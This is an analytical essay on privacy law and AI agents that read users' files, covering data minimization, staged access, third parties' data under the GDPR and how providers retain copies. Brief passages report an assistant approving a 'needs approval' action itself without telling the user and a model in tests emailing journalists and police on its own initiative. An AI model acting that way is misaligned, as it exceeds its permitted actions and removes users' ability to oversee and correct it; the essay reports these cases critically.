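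Model context contamination occurs when information that is unnecessary or inappropriate for the task enters the context window. If an agent opens a hospital letter while looking for a payslip, the letter usually stays in the context for the rest of the session and can influence later answers. If the user then asks for a cover note to a lender, the model might mention the illness to explain a gap in earnings. Kochar and colleagues approach this problem through contextual integrity, a theory under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A hospital may properly send the letter to its patient, but the patient would not expect the contents to reach a lender.

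Tool over-privilege means that an agent's tools can reach more than the task needs. It is hard to grant minimal access without burdening the user before anyone knows exactly what data the task requires. MiniScope, one of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, uses mathematical optimization to find the smallest set of permissions a task needs. On a Mac, even that set might include Full Disk Access if one of the mortgage papers was in the Mail app's storage.

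Narrower permissions reduce contamination but do not prevent it, because even a file that the task requires can contain much that it does not.

### What Kochar and colleagues propose and test

Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". Kochar and colleagues would instead measure necessity against the task the user authorized. By default, an agent could collect only the data the task needs, use it only for that task and keep it only as long as the task needs it. Exceptions would require "demonstrably informed consent", which means proof that the person understood the important terms.

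Kochar and colleagues also audited the documented privacy controls of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. Of the 28 products where the setting could apply, 21 let someone limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach, but only 11 offered a way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. Only 7 of the 30 could filter or mask sensitive data. The companies documented the default for just 40% of the settings and actions in the audit, so users often cannot tell what an agent may do if they change nothing. They did not test whether the controls work.

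They built eight prototypes to see whether software could carry out such preferences. In one, a user gives a productivity assistant access to files and web search. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behavior in the background. Without a check, the assistant can use both immediately, as if the original consent covered them. The prototype compares each tool call with a record of what the user agreed to and keeps the new tools off until the user approves them.

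A travel-booking prototype can take six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to an airline. Under the platform's default settings, four of the six run without the user's approval. With privacy preferences on, the agent must ask before any action the user has not explicitly allowed, and it declines it if the user is unavailable.

In the prototypes for travel planning, medical questions, web search and email revision, the user received the same result with the preferences on or off. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the preferences mostly blocked storage, profiling and advertising, which the answers did not depend on. In another prototype, an agent researched a phone across eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honored the user's preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI provider's own log was almost unchanged.

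The prototypes show that software can apply a limit once someone has set it. But none of them had to determine which of a user's files a request required, so the semantic boundary problem remains unsolved. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that clear task boundaries are hard to establish.

### Strict and flexible readings of "necessary"

In the invented mortgage search, an agent that searched the whole disk opened 25 files, and one limited to two named folders opened 11. Both found the 9 files the lender needed.

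The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, states that organizations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". An organization needs a justifiable reason for an agent to access and use the information. The ICO also warns that agents may seek out new personal information without people's knowledge, or reuse information that an organization collected for another purpose.

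This rule would clearly prevent an agent from indexing the disk in case the user someday applied for a loan. It is less clear about a file that might be one of the nine, because the agent may need that file now. A reasonable reading is that the agent may open a file with a name such as "statement_march.pdf", but not a file that is merely on the same disk.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply data minimization. Many wanted an organization or user to choose in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some suggested giving the agent access to more information once it had been shown to work correctly, and others preferred wide access from the start because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO did not choose between these approaches and left its detailed expectations to later guidance.

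In *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) argues for a more flexible reading of the principle. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded partly by more than 85 member companies. It says that data minimization sets no fixed limit on volume, that developers cannot always predict which data will be relevant, and that defining necessity too narrowly could hold back useful AI. Most of its argument concerns training models. CIPL expects that deployed systems will typically need less data, and it accepts that agents that choose their own data pose particular challenges.

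CIPL's account of necessity would allow additional data if the benefit outweighs the risk to people, which might excuse a whole-disk search that saved the user some effort. But it also defines necessary data as essential, "not merely useful", and requires organizations to consider less intrusive alternatives. In one of its examples, which supports this stricter standard, the French data protection authority refused a pharmaceutical company's request to process the records of all active patients at the medical centers in a research project, because most of them did not have prostate cancer, the disease under study. Searching a whole disk for nine papers is similarly broad.

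CIPL also proposes a five-step test: define the purpose and how to measure success, consider less intrusive alternatives, show that the amount of data is necessary, limit how long the organization keeps it, and review the decision. The whole-disk search would probably fail the second and third steps, since a narrower search was available and the 14 extra files contributed nothing. That judgment relies on hindsight, however. If the two folders had held only eight of the papers, the agent would have had a good reason to look elsewhere. CIPL's point about unpredictability therefore supports letting an agent widen its search when it needs to, but does not justify giving it access to the whole disk at the start.

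In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Biega and Finck argue that systems for profiling, personalization and automated decisions could use much less data than they do. They cite research showing that more data often brings diminishing returns, for example when more details about users are added to improve personalized search. In simulations, search and recommendation systems could still personalize results reasonably well after researchers randomly shuffled data in users' profiles.

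This evidence doesn't apply well to the finished mortgage application. A recommendation system can lose a few product ratings without much harm, but an application missing one required payslip is incomplete. Biega and Finck's examples of local processing are more relevant. In one design, the user's device keeps the detailed search history and sends the provider only broad topics of interest. Similarly, agent software could search the disk locally and send a cloud model only passages from the files most likely to be relevant.

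Biega and Finck also warn that using less data can reduce accuracy only slightly on average but affect some people or groups more than others. For example, a narrow search would work for an employee who keeps payslips in a tidy folder, but it might fail for a freelancer whose proof of income is spread across invoices, emails and scans with numbered filenames. A fair rule on access therefore needs a way to widen the search.

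### Staged access

These sources support a standard in which the user's request sets the purpose and the agent's access grows in stages. No regulator or court appears to have adopted it as a legal test. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on December 4, 2026, that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about agents and related model training (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*), so more specific expectations may follow.

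The provider of a consumer's cloud agent is probably the data controller, and it can state that its purpose is to carry out the user's individual requests. Each request then determines what data is relevant. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party considered "improving users' experience" usually too vague to count as a specific purpose. "Helping with whatever comes up" has the same problem. If a request is vague, the agent can ask the user to clarify it before searching.

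| Stage | What the model receives | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Names | File names in the folders likeliest to hold the papers | A name suggests one of the papers on the lender's list |
| Extracts | A heading, or a few lines around a search term | The extract fits the right person, type of document and period |
| Whole files | The document, or only the pages that matter | A required paper is still missing |
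| Wider search | Names in another folder or app | The user has agreed to the new location |

The order matters because a content search produces extracts, which came from 60 files in the mortgage example. Under staged access, the agent would run that search only in the likely folders, and would list file names only there, since names can also be revealing. Where names are uninformative, as with numbered scans, the agent may need to read at least a heading to identify a document.

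The model does not always need the whole file even when the lender does. Once the agent has found the right bank statement by its heading, its software can copy the file into the application folder without sending the transactions to the model. If the task is to enter the closing balance on a form, the model needs that figure but not most of the page.

Some files an agent opens, such as a draft tax return, will turn out to be unnecessary for the task. The fairest test is whether the agent had a good reason to open the file, given what it had already found. If files were judged in hindsight, every wrong guess would be a breach, and an agent could comply only by knowing in advance which files it needed.

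### How Articles 25 and 35 support the stages

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data minimization into their systems, both when they design the processing and when they carry it out. By default, they must process only the personal data necessary for "each specific purpose". This duty covers how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it.

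That wording supports treating each request separately and starting with file names and extracts. A provider should make narrower access the default instead of starting with the whole disk and offering a narrower setting in a menu. The general design duty takes account of cost and available technology, so the provider might object that several small reads are slower than one large one. But extracts reduce the amount of text the model has to process, which offsets some of the added time and expense.

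Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people, particularly if it uses new technology. An agent that searches many people's private disks would probably require one. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and set out measures to address them.

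A provider cannot assess every request separately, but it can assess its search method. It could plant medical letters, family messages and mortgage papers on test computers, then compare a staged search with unrestricted access. It should measure how many of the required papers each method found, how much unneeded text reached the model and how sensitive that text was. The provider must also review the assessment when the risks change, for example when an update lets the agent search messages. Such a change occurs in Kochar and colleagues' productivity prototype, where new tools arrived six months after the user's original consent.

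### When the task grows

Suppose the mortgage agent finds that the lender wants a letter confirming a gift from a parent, and the letter is not in the two folders. The purpose is still the mortgage application, but the agent now needs access to another place. It should tell the user that the letter is missing and where it proposes to look, such as in emails from that parent since January. If the user agrees, the agent can again start with names or subject lines there.

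The permission should expire when the task ends. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could not withdraw a folder permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it when reopened. A user who reopened the mortgage session months later for a different task would therefore give the agent access to the same folders.

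When the purpose changes, the provider has to apply the compatibility factors in Article 6(4). Checking the figures on the completed mortgage form is closely linked to the request, but using the bank statements to suggest a cheaper energy supplier is not and would need its own request or a separate feature.

Profiling and advertising are much further from the request. Someone who opens their bank statements to an agent for a mortgage application would not expect the provider to infer their spending habits and sell advertisements based on them, which could lead to offers that exploit a debt or an illness. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The case did not concern agents, but a disk contains data at least as varied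 as a social media account does. Kochar and colleagues would prohibit such secondary uses unless the user explicitly chose them. In their audit, only 14 of 29 products offered even an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data for advertising.

### Permission fatigue

A person who has to approve every file will probably stop reading the prompts. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue."

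Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test described on the website Hyrax, in which people reviewing a mix of commands caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline.

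These figures concern harmful commands, so they do not measure how well people or classifiers recognize unnecessary reads. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reports that Claude Code could generally read files without interruption and asked before actions such as modifying or moving them. Prompting for every read would add many more requests for users who already approve almost all of them.

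Staged access does not require the user to approve each file. If a file is necessary for the request, the provider can usually rely on that necessity instead of consent. The user has to decide only before the agent goes beyond the agreed places or starts a new task. In the mortgage example, the user would make two decisions, approving the two folders at the start and a search of the parent's emails later, instead of the 25 needed to approve every file that the whole-disk search opened.

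People may pay more attention to a decision about the whole task than to individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This is only indirect evidence about privacy, since programmers may reject a plan because they want a different technical solution, but it shows that they do not approve everything automatically. A plan for reading should be similarly concrete. It should list the folders, the kinds of papers and what the agent will do if one of them is missing.

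An automatic reviewer could also reduce the number of prompts, but users need to know when it is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner found that under the "Needs approval" setting in Claude's chat app, Claude sometimes approved an action itself without notifying the user. In one case, it created an email draft and then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. A reviewer that works this way could approve a search of private messages for the gift letter when the user expected the agent to ask first.

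The provider cannot rely on user settings alone to limit an agent's access. The ICO thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to maintain controls on agents without help, and it expects suppliers to provide systems suited to their customers. For a disk search, that means the provider must limit what the agent reads even when the user approves every prompt.

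## What is owed to other people whose data is on the machine?

A user who approves a search plan can consent only for themselves. Their disk also holds friends' messages, a partner's payslips, clients' contracts and, if they are a doctor, patients' letters. None of these people agreed to let an agent read about them, and most will never learn that one did. Where a provider or an employer is the data controller, it owes these people duties under the GDPR that the user cannot waive.

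### Why the user's permission is not enough

One person's messages can involve thousands of others. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates one of the researchers in chat, using ten years of his private messages. The archive involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented, and some of his correspondents had since died. The team worked under an ethics review, removed other people's names and did not train a model on the messages. A home user who connects an agent to a similar archive is unlikely to take any of these precautions.

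The ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app started a public argument about users' correspondents. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the security specialist Paul Walsh compares the plugin to spyware because the people he writes to would never learn of it. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, calls the comparison "a little too strong", since the feature is off until the user turns it on. Requiring users to opt in is a good defense of how OpenAI treats them, but it does not help their correspondents. Users could already forward or screenshot messages they had picked out, but an agent can search years of conversations at once.

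Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, written for journalists and their sources, points out that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has given a chatbot access to the conversation. Apple's October notice about Full Disk Access also mentions the privacy of "the people users are communicating with" (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*).

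Researchers have paid little attention to people whose data is on someone else's machine. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and counted 123 instances of another person's involvement with an assistant. In only 8 of those instances (6.5%) was that person involved through information in the user's messages, files or other resources.

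### Contextual integrity and a sister's letter

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, so information that isn't secret can still be off limits for some uses.

Suppose the user's sister sent them a hospital letter and asked for advice about an operation. The user saved the letter in the Downloads folder. To find mortgage papers, the agent searches the whole disk for the word "statement", finds it in the letter and opens the file. Later it drafts a cover note to the lender.

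| | Sister asks for advice | Agent opens the letter | Cover note mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sister | User, through the agent software | User, through the agent |
| Recipient | User | Provider | Lender |
| Subject | Sister | Sister | Sister |
| Type of information | Health | Health | Health |
| Terms | In confidence, to get advice | Under the provider's terms, to find mortgage papers | To assess a loan |

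The cover note clearly breaks the norms under which the sister shared the letter, but it is harder to say whether the provider's handling of the letter does. An email company may already have carried the letter, and people accept that it handles messages in order to deliver them. The agent's provider resembles the email company if it processes the text for one request and then deletes it, but it is using the sister's information for its own purposes if it trains a model on the letter or adds the illness to a profile.

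Nissenbaum's later work allows norms to change. A new flow of information that departs from them is suspect, but people can defend it if it serves the values of the setting better than the old practice did. If the user asks the agent to explain the letter's medical terms so they can advise their sister, the provider receives the same text, but the agent uses it for the reason she sent it. She might still object to the provider receiving it. The mortgage search can't be defended this way, because reading the letter helped neither her nor the application.

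Purpose limitation covers only part of what is owed to other people. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that the legal idea of purpose does not match contextual integrity's broader account, and that privacy depends partly on whether information moved legitimately between contexts. This difference matters in practice for agents because the provider sets its purpose when it first receives the letter, so the legal test starts from the mortgage request rather than the sister's reason for writing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes such transfers as a particularly acute concern when they cross contexts that users would keep separate.

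The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, tells the agent in one prompt that a family group chat is not a place for medical or financial detail. This is a sensible default, but a family arranging a parent's care may use its chat to share those details.

### A legal basis other than the user's consent

The household exemption usually frees the user from the GDPR, but Wellyanto and colleagues stress that it grants no permission. A provider or employer that is a controller needs its own legal basis under Article 6 to process the sister's letter. The user's consent is not enough, because consent must come from the person the data is about. The user's contract with the provider is not enough either, because the contract basis applies only when that person is a party to the contract.

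The most likely legal basis is legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). The controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the other person's interests must not override it. Helping a customer find mortgage papers is a legitimate interest. Whether opening the letter was necessary depends on how the agent searched, so a provider that used staged access would have a better case than one that searched the whole disk.

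European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in payment apps. An app that reads a customer's bank account also receives data about people who sent the customer money or received it from them, whom the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls silent parties. According to Timelex's *EDPB clarifies interplay between GDPR and PSD2*, the EDPB accepted legitimate interest as the basis for processing their data, with safeguards such as encryption and limits on how much is processed. It allowed companies to use that data for another purpose only when a law requires it. By analogy, an agent's provider could process the sister's name in a bank transfer while reading the statement for the mortgage, but could not train a model on it. The justification for processing the hospital letter is weaker because the task did not need it.

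### Notice under Article 14

When a controller obtains someone's personal data from another source, Article 14 requires the controller to tell that person who it is, what kinds of data it has, why it has them, and where they came from. Thomas Helbing's *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained* gives one month as the latest deadline. It lists four narrow exceptions: the person already has the information, notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, a law provides for the processing, or professional secrecy applies. The current UK text, in *Rights of the data subject*, also exempts controllers when notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

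Taken literally, Article 14 would require the provider to tell the sister that it had received her hospital letter from the user's laptop. The provider might have to search the user's contacts for her address, and the notice would tell her what the user had been doing. An archive like the one Wellyanto and colleagues used could require 2,949 such notices.

The closest recent guidance concerns scraping websites to train AI. In a draft published for consultation in July 2026, the EDPB (2026) weighs the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards against the effort of contacting everyone. A developer that collects up to 20 years of web posts without direct identifiers may publish a general notice instead of contacting each person, but one that collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, should inform each of them.

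Messages on a laptop resemble the closed group's posts because they are often recent and come with names and phone numbers, so a provider cannot assume that the exception applies. Its best argument for the exception is that it would have to keep and study data it ought to delete in order to contact people. Even if that argument succeeds, the provider must publish a notice, although someone who has never used an agent has little reason to read its provider's privacy policy.

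### Health data and facts that can be inferred

Article 9 is a greater obstacle because it prohibits processing special categories of data, including health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A user can give explicit consent for their own hospital letter but not for their sister's. The other exceptions, which include medical care, legal claims and data that a person has manifestly made public, do not cover a private letter found during a mortgage search.

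The prohibition also covers facts that someone could infer. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required declarations of interests, which could name a partner, to be published online. The Court of Justice held that the partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied (Van Bael & Bellis, *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*). According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a controller needs a basis under both Article 6 and Article 9 for any data "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts. On a laptop, that could include a friend's wedding invitation, a partner's payments to a fertility clinic or a file name containing "biopsy".

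In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the controller intended to collect sensitive data. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Read strictly, these judgments would prevent a provider that is a controller from processing almost any large collection of private messages, since some will mention a friend's health.

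### Where compliance is impractical

An agent often cannot tell that a file is a medical letter until it has read some of it. The EU Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty with search engines in *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019). It held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies to a search engine only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the article applies when someone asks the operator to remove a link.

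The EDPB's draft cautiously extends this reasoning to scraping. The scraping must resemble a search engine's activity, the controller must collect the sensitive data only incidentally, and identifying that data beforehand must be difficult or impossible. The controller must also filter out what it can in advance, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, and keep such data out of the model's answers. The EDPB warns that this is not a general exemption.

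The comparison with a search engine is weak, even though an agent's provider could argue that it meets most of these conditions. A search engine indexes published pages, while an agent reads private letters. The sister also cannot ask a provider to delete a letter she doesn't know it has. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticizes the draft for admitting practical limits without always adjusting its requirements to them. That criticism applies even more to private disks, about which the draft gives no guidance.

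The EDPB's draft payment guidelines were firmer. According to Global Compliance News, they required a company to use technical measures to prevent the processing of special categories of data when no exception allows it. For an agent, that would mean screening files on the laptop before any text goes to the provider.

Organizations can sometimes avoid collecting other people's data by asking a narrower question. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Downloading the list exposes every guest, but the organizer could answer yes or no instead. The AEPD also says that any extra processing an agent introduces needs its own legal basis and, for special categories of data, an exception. Its guidance does not cover home use.

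Wellyanto and colleagues would give correspondents some control through the messaging platforms, which could notify them, let them refuse access to a particular conversation and let them withdraw access later. This would work better for new messages than old ones, because some correspondents have died or can't be reached. It would fail if an agent could still read a local copy of the archive, as ChatGPT's plugin does on a Mac. Apple could prevent that, as it does on the iPhone, where Gruber notes that no permission lets another company's app read a user's iMessages.

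### Lawyers' and doctors' confidentiality

Some professionals also owe a duty of confidentiality. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own, generally prohibits lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to that information. In a 2024 opinion, the association advised lawyers to get informed consent before entering such information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

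A lawyer's duty of confidentiality under Rule 1.6 covers client files whatever task the agent is doing. A lawyer who asks an agent to find their own mortgage papers could therefore breach the rule if the agent opens a client's letter in the same folder. Keeping client files under a separate account that the agent cannot reach would avoid the problem.

Confidentiality also complicates record-keeping. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that investigators must be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but that the audit trail may contain intimate information about patients.

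### Ignore, mention, remember or report

Once the agent has opened the sister's letter, it could ignore the contents, mention them to the user, remember them for later tasks or report them to someone else. No law appears to address this choice directly. The closest match is the EDPB's proposed duty to delete sensitive data as soon as a controller identifies it, but that duty concerns training data.

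A broader duty to disregard would require the agent to leave an incidental find out of its answers, its memory and its later tasks. This would protect the sister from most of the harm, which would come from what others did with the letter after the agent opened it. It would also remove a reason to search widely, since a provider would gain nothing from the extra files. In 2015, the legal scholar Orin Kerr made a similar proposal for police searches of computers. Officers may have to look through a whole drive to find the evidence named in a warrant, so he suggested letting them look but restricting their use of everything else they find.

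The user's own interests are a reason not to make the duty absolute. Most users would want to know if the agent found a notice that their home insurance lapses on Friday, and a brief mention exposes nobody else because the notice concerns the user. Even a private mention of other people's information can do harm. On a shared family computer, for example, the agent might tell the user about a letter from their partner's divorce lawyer. The Meta employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her about her sister's Signal message, even though the message was addressed to her.

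Safety is a stronger objection. Suppose the agent finds an unread message in which a friend says he plans to kill himself that night. The agent should put the friend's life ahead of his privacy and tell the user, who knows the friend and can judge whether the message is serious. Existing rules make similar exceptions. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, although for health data the person the data describes must be unable to consent. Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

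Reporting a find to outsiders is much riskier. An agent sees fragments, and what looks like evidence of a crime may be a draft novel or a dispute that ended years ago. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic action, sometimes emailing journalists and the police, when it found serious wrongdoing and had both command-line access and instructions to take initiative. An agent that did this after misreading a family's files could do great damage before anyone corrected the mistake. But a provider cannot promise to disregard everything, because US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, though not to search for it.

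Storing other people's data in the agent's memory is the hardest to justify. An emergency may call for a prompt warning, but it doesn't call for a permanent record, and a stored diagnosis could resurface in an unrelated task months later. The AEPD raises the same concern about customer service agents, asking whether the memory they use for future cases needs to contain past customers' personal data.

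A reasonable default would therefore be for the agent to disregard other people's information, except to warn the user about a serious and immediate danger. The agent could also briefly mention an urgent matter that concerns only the user. Telling the agent to ignore the letter would not be enough while the letter's text remained in the context window, so the agent software would have to remove that text before the agent continued.

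## What happens to file contents after the agent has read them?

Removing the sister's letter from the context window stops the model from using it in that session, but other copies usually remain. The transcript on the laptop may contain the whole letter, the provider may keep another copy for weeks or years, and the agent's long-term memory may include a note about the operation. The user can see and delete only some of these copies.

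### The copies one file can leave

| Copy | Where it usually is | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Agent software, and the provider's servers while the model runs | Partly | Yes, by ending the session |
| Summary of a long session | Context window and transcript | Sometimes | Yes, with the transcript |
| Transcript | User's disk | Yes | Yes |
| Saved chat and uploaded files | Provider's servers | Yes | Yes, usually after a delay |
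| Logs and caches | Provider's servers | No | No, but they expire |
| Long-term memory | User's disk or provider's servers | Often | Often |
| Safety-review copy | Provider's servers | No | No |
| Training data | Provider's servers | No | Rarely |

The letter stays in the context window until the session ends or the agent software shortens the conversation, which can be a long time later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, one of the company's models has a default context window of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in those products. That is roughly 375,000 English words, enough for hundreds of letters.

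When a session approaches the limit, the agent software usually has the model summarize the earlier part and then continues from the summary. The summary leaves out most of the letter's text but keeps whatever looks important, so it may include the fact that the user's sister is having an operation but not the clinic's address. The full letter normally stays in the transcript.

Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, so other programs running under the user's account can normally read them. A backup program may also copy them to another disk, where the copies can outlast the default 30-day limit. Users can shorten this limit in Claude Code's settings. Deleting the letter from the Downloads folder does not remove its text from the transcript, so a later agent that searches the whole disk for "statement" could find it there.

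A provider may keep a file after the user deletes the chat that used it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete files saved in ChatGPT's Library or Space collections. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* describes a checkbox that lets some users delete the chat and its files together. In the older Mac app, a screenshot may start uploading before the user sends the message, so someone who decides against sharing it may already have shared it.

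Providers also log what they receive. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard retention period for text that businesses send to its models through their own software. The company keeps the text longer if it needs to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. The agent software resends the earlier conversation with each request, so providers can save time by caching a processed form of it, usually for a few minutes or hours.

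A provider may keep a copy for safety review even when the user has chosen not to save anything. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Under the privacy notice for Gemini apps in effect in 2025, Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Google stored these chats separately from the user's account, so clearing the account's history did not delete them.

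Users sometimes create another copy of file contents by reporting a fault. When a Claude Code user sends a report with the `/feedback` command, Anthropic receives the full conversation history and keeps it for five years. A separate survey asks whether Anthropic may look at the session, and if the user agrees, the program uploads the transcript and the raw log, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. The program first removes text that matches known patterns for access keys and tokens, which are used to log in to online services, but it uploads other file contents unchanged. Someone who reports that the agent filled in a rental form badly may therefore also send Anthropic the payslip that the agent read.

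The copy in training data is the hardest to delete. OpenAI's deletion promise excludes chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Separating a hospital letter from the account does not remove the sister's name from the letter, and even without the name, the diagnosis, clinic and date might identify her. Once a company has trained a model on the letter, the model contains no separate record of it to erase, although models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on.

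### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promise

When Meta launched Muse in September, it described how the agent stores data (Meta, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic give retention periods in their help pages. The table compares the three companies' terms, gives the date of each entry, and includes what journalists have reported about Muse.

| | Muse | ChatGPT Work | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
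| Where sessions are | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Sept. 2026) | User's computer or account; local work may also leave a cloud copy (Dec. 2026) | User's account, if signed in (July 2026) | User's disk and Anthropic's servers (May 2026) |
| How long | No period given at launch (Sept. 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat (Nov. 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat (July 2026) | Disk: 30 days. Servers: 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training (May 2026) |
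| Training on consumers' data | On by default (Dec. 2026) | On by default (June 2026) | If the user allows it (July 2026) | If the user allows it (May 2026) |
| Copies for review or improvement | De-identified "lessons" (Oct. 2026) | Kept longer if security requires (Nov. 2026) | Kept longer if security or safety requires (July 2026) | Sessions the user shares: 6 months or 5 years (May 2026) |
| Deletion | "Forget" command, which may leave the original message (Oct. 2026) | Within 30 days, with exceptions (Nov. 2026) | Archive first, then delete; within 30 days, with exceptions (July 2026) | User can delete local files and web sessions (May 2026) |
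| Business terms | Launched for consumers (Sept. 2026) | Employer can set the retention period (Nov. 2026) | No training by default (undated) | No training by default; 30 days, or zero retention for some customers (May 2026) |

OpenAI says that when a ChatGPT user opts out of training, the choice covers only new chats. Opting out with Meta's Muse also keeps earlier interactions out of any future training, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Meta's rule is better for someone who discovers the setting after the agent has read a private file.

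Meta also announced at the EU launch that it does not train on interactions containing private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages. This partly addresses the concern about what other people write to Muse's users. But the exclusion may not cover a hospital letter saved as a PDF, even if the sister sent it in a private message.

OpenAI's description of local work has changed. In July 2026, in a passage that Willison quoted, the company wrote that desktop Work threads and local files "remain on that computer." By December, OpenAI warned on its help page that it might keep messages and task context in the cloud even if the agent worked on the user's computer. The product gained features in between, so both statements may have been accurate at the time. But a user who relied on the first one would now be wrong about where a payslip might be stored.

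Disconnecting an app such as Gmail stops Codex from getting new data but leaves the old data in any chat that used it, according to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. Archiving a chat doesn't delete its data either. In June 2026, a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, that the cloud version of Codex offered no way to delete sessions. By July, the help page had instructions for permanently deleting archived chats, but it describes chats that users delete "locally", so it may not answer the complaint about cloud sessions.

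Business customers generally get better terms. OpenAI does not train on business data by default and gives larger organizations control over retention, according to its *Codex manual*. According to Mistral AI's *Privacy*, the French company may train on conversations from the free version of its assistant, Vibe, unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on those from paid plans. Because these terms depend on who pays for the account, the sister's letter gets less protection if her brother opens it with a free agent at home than if he uses his employer's.

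### How long is each copy necessary?

Storage limitation, the rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary for its purpose, applies to each copy separately. In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), a Hungarian internet and television company had copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault. It forgot to delete the database, and an ethical hacker got in about 18 months later. The EU's Court of Justice held that making the copy could be compatible with the original purpose, but that the company could not keep the copy longer than necessary for testing and correcting errors.

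A provider cannot justify keeping its copy of a payslip by pointing out that the user still has the original. An agent that reads the payslip to fill in a rental form may need it for only 20 minutes. Letting the user resume the work is a reason to keep a transcript for days or weeks, and detecting abuse might be a reason to keep a log that long. Neither reason justifies keeping the payslip for five years.

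Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. Its stated purposes for the longer period are model development and safety improvements. Five years might be defensible for questions that users chose to share, but it is much harder to defend for letters that the agent opened by mistake, because those letters may describe people who never agreed to share anything.

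Providers could set a shorter retention period for file contents than for the rest of the session. The agent software already separates tool results from what the user types so that the model can tell them apart. Mistral AI makes a similar distinction for Vibe, which fetches data from connected services when a task needs it. Mistral AI does not store that data permanently or train on it, even on the free plan. The model's answers may still repeat what it read, but a shorter period for file contents would remove the provider's copies of letters that the agent opened and never used.

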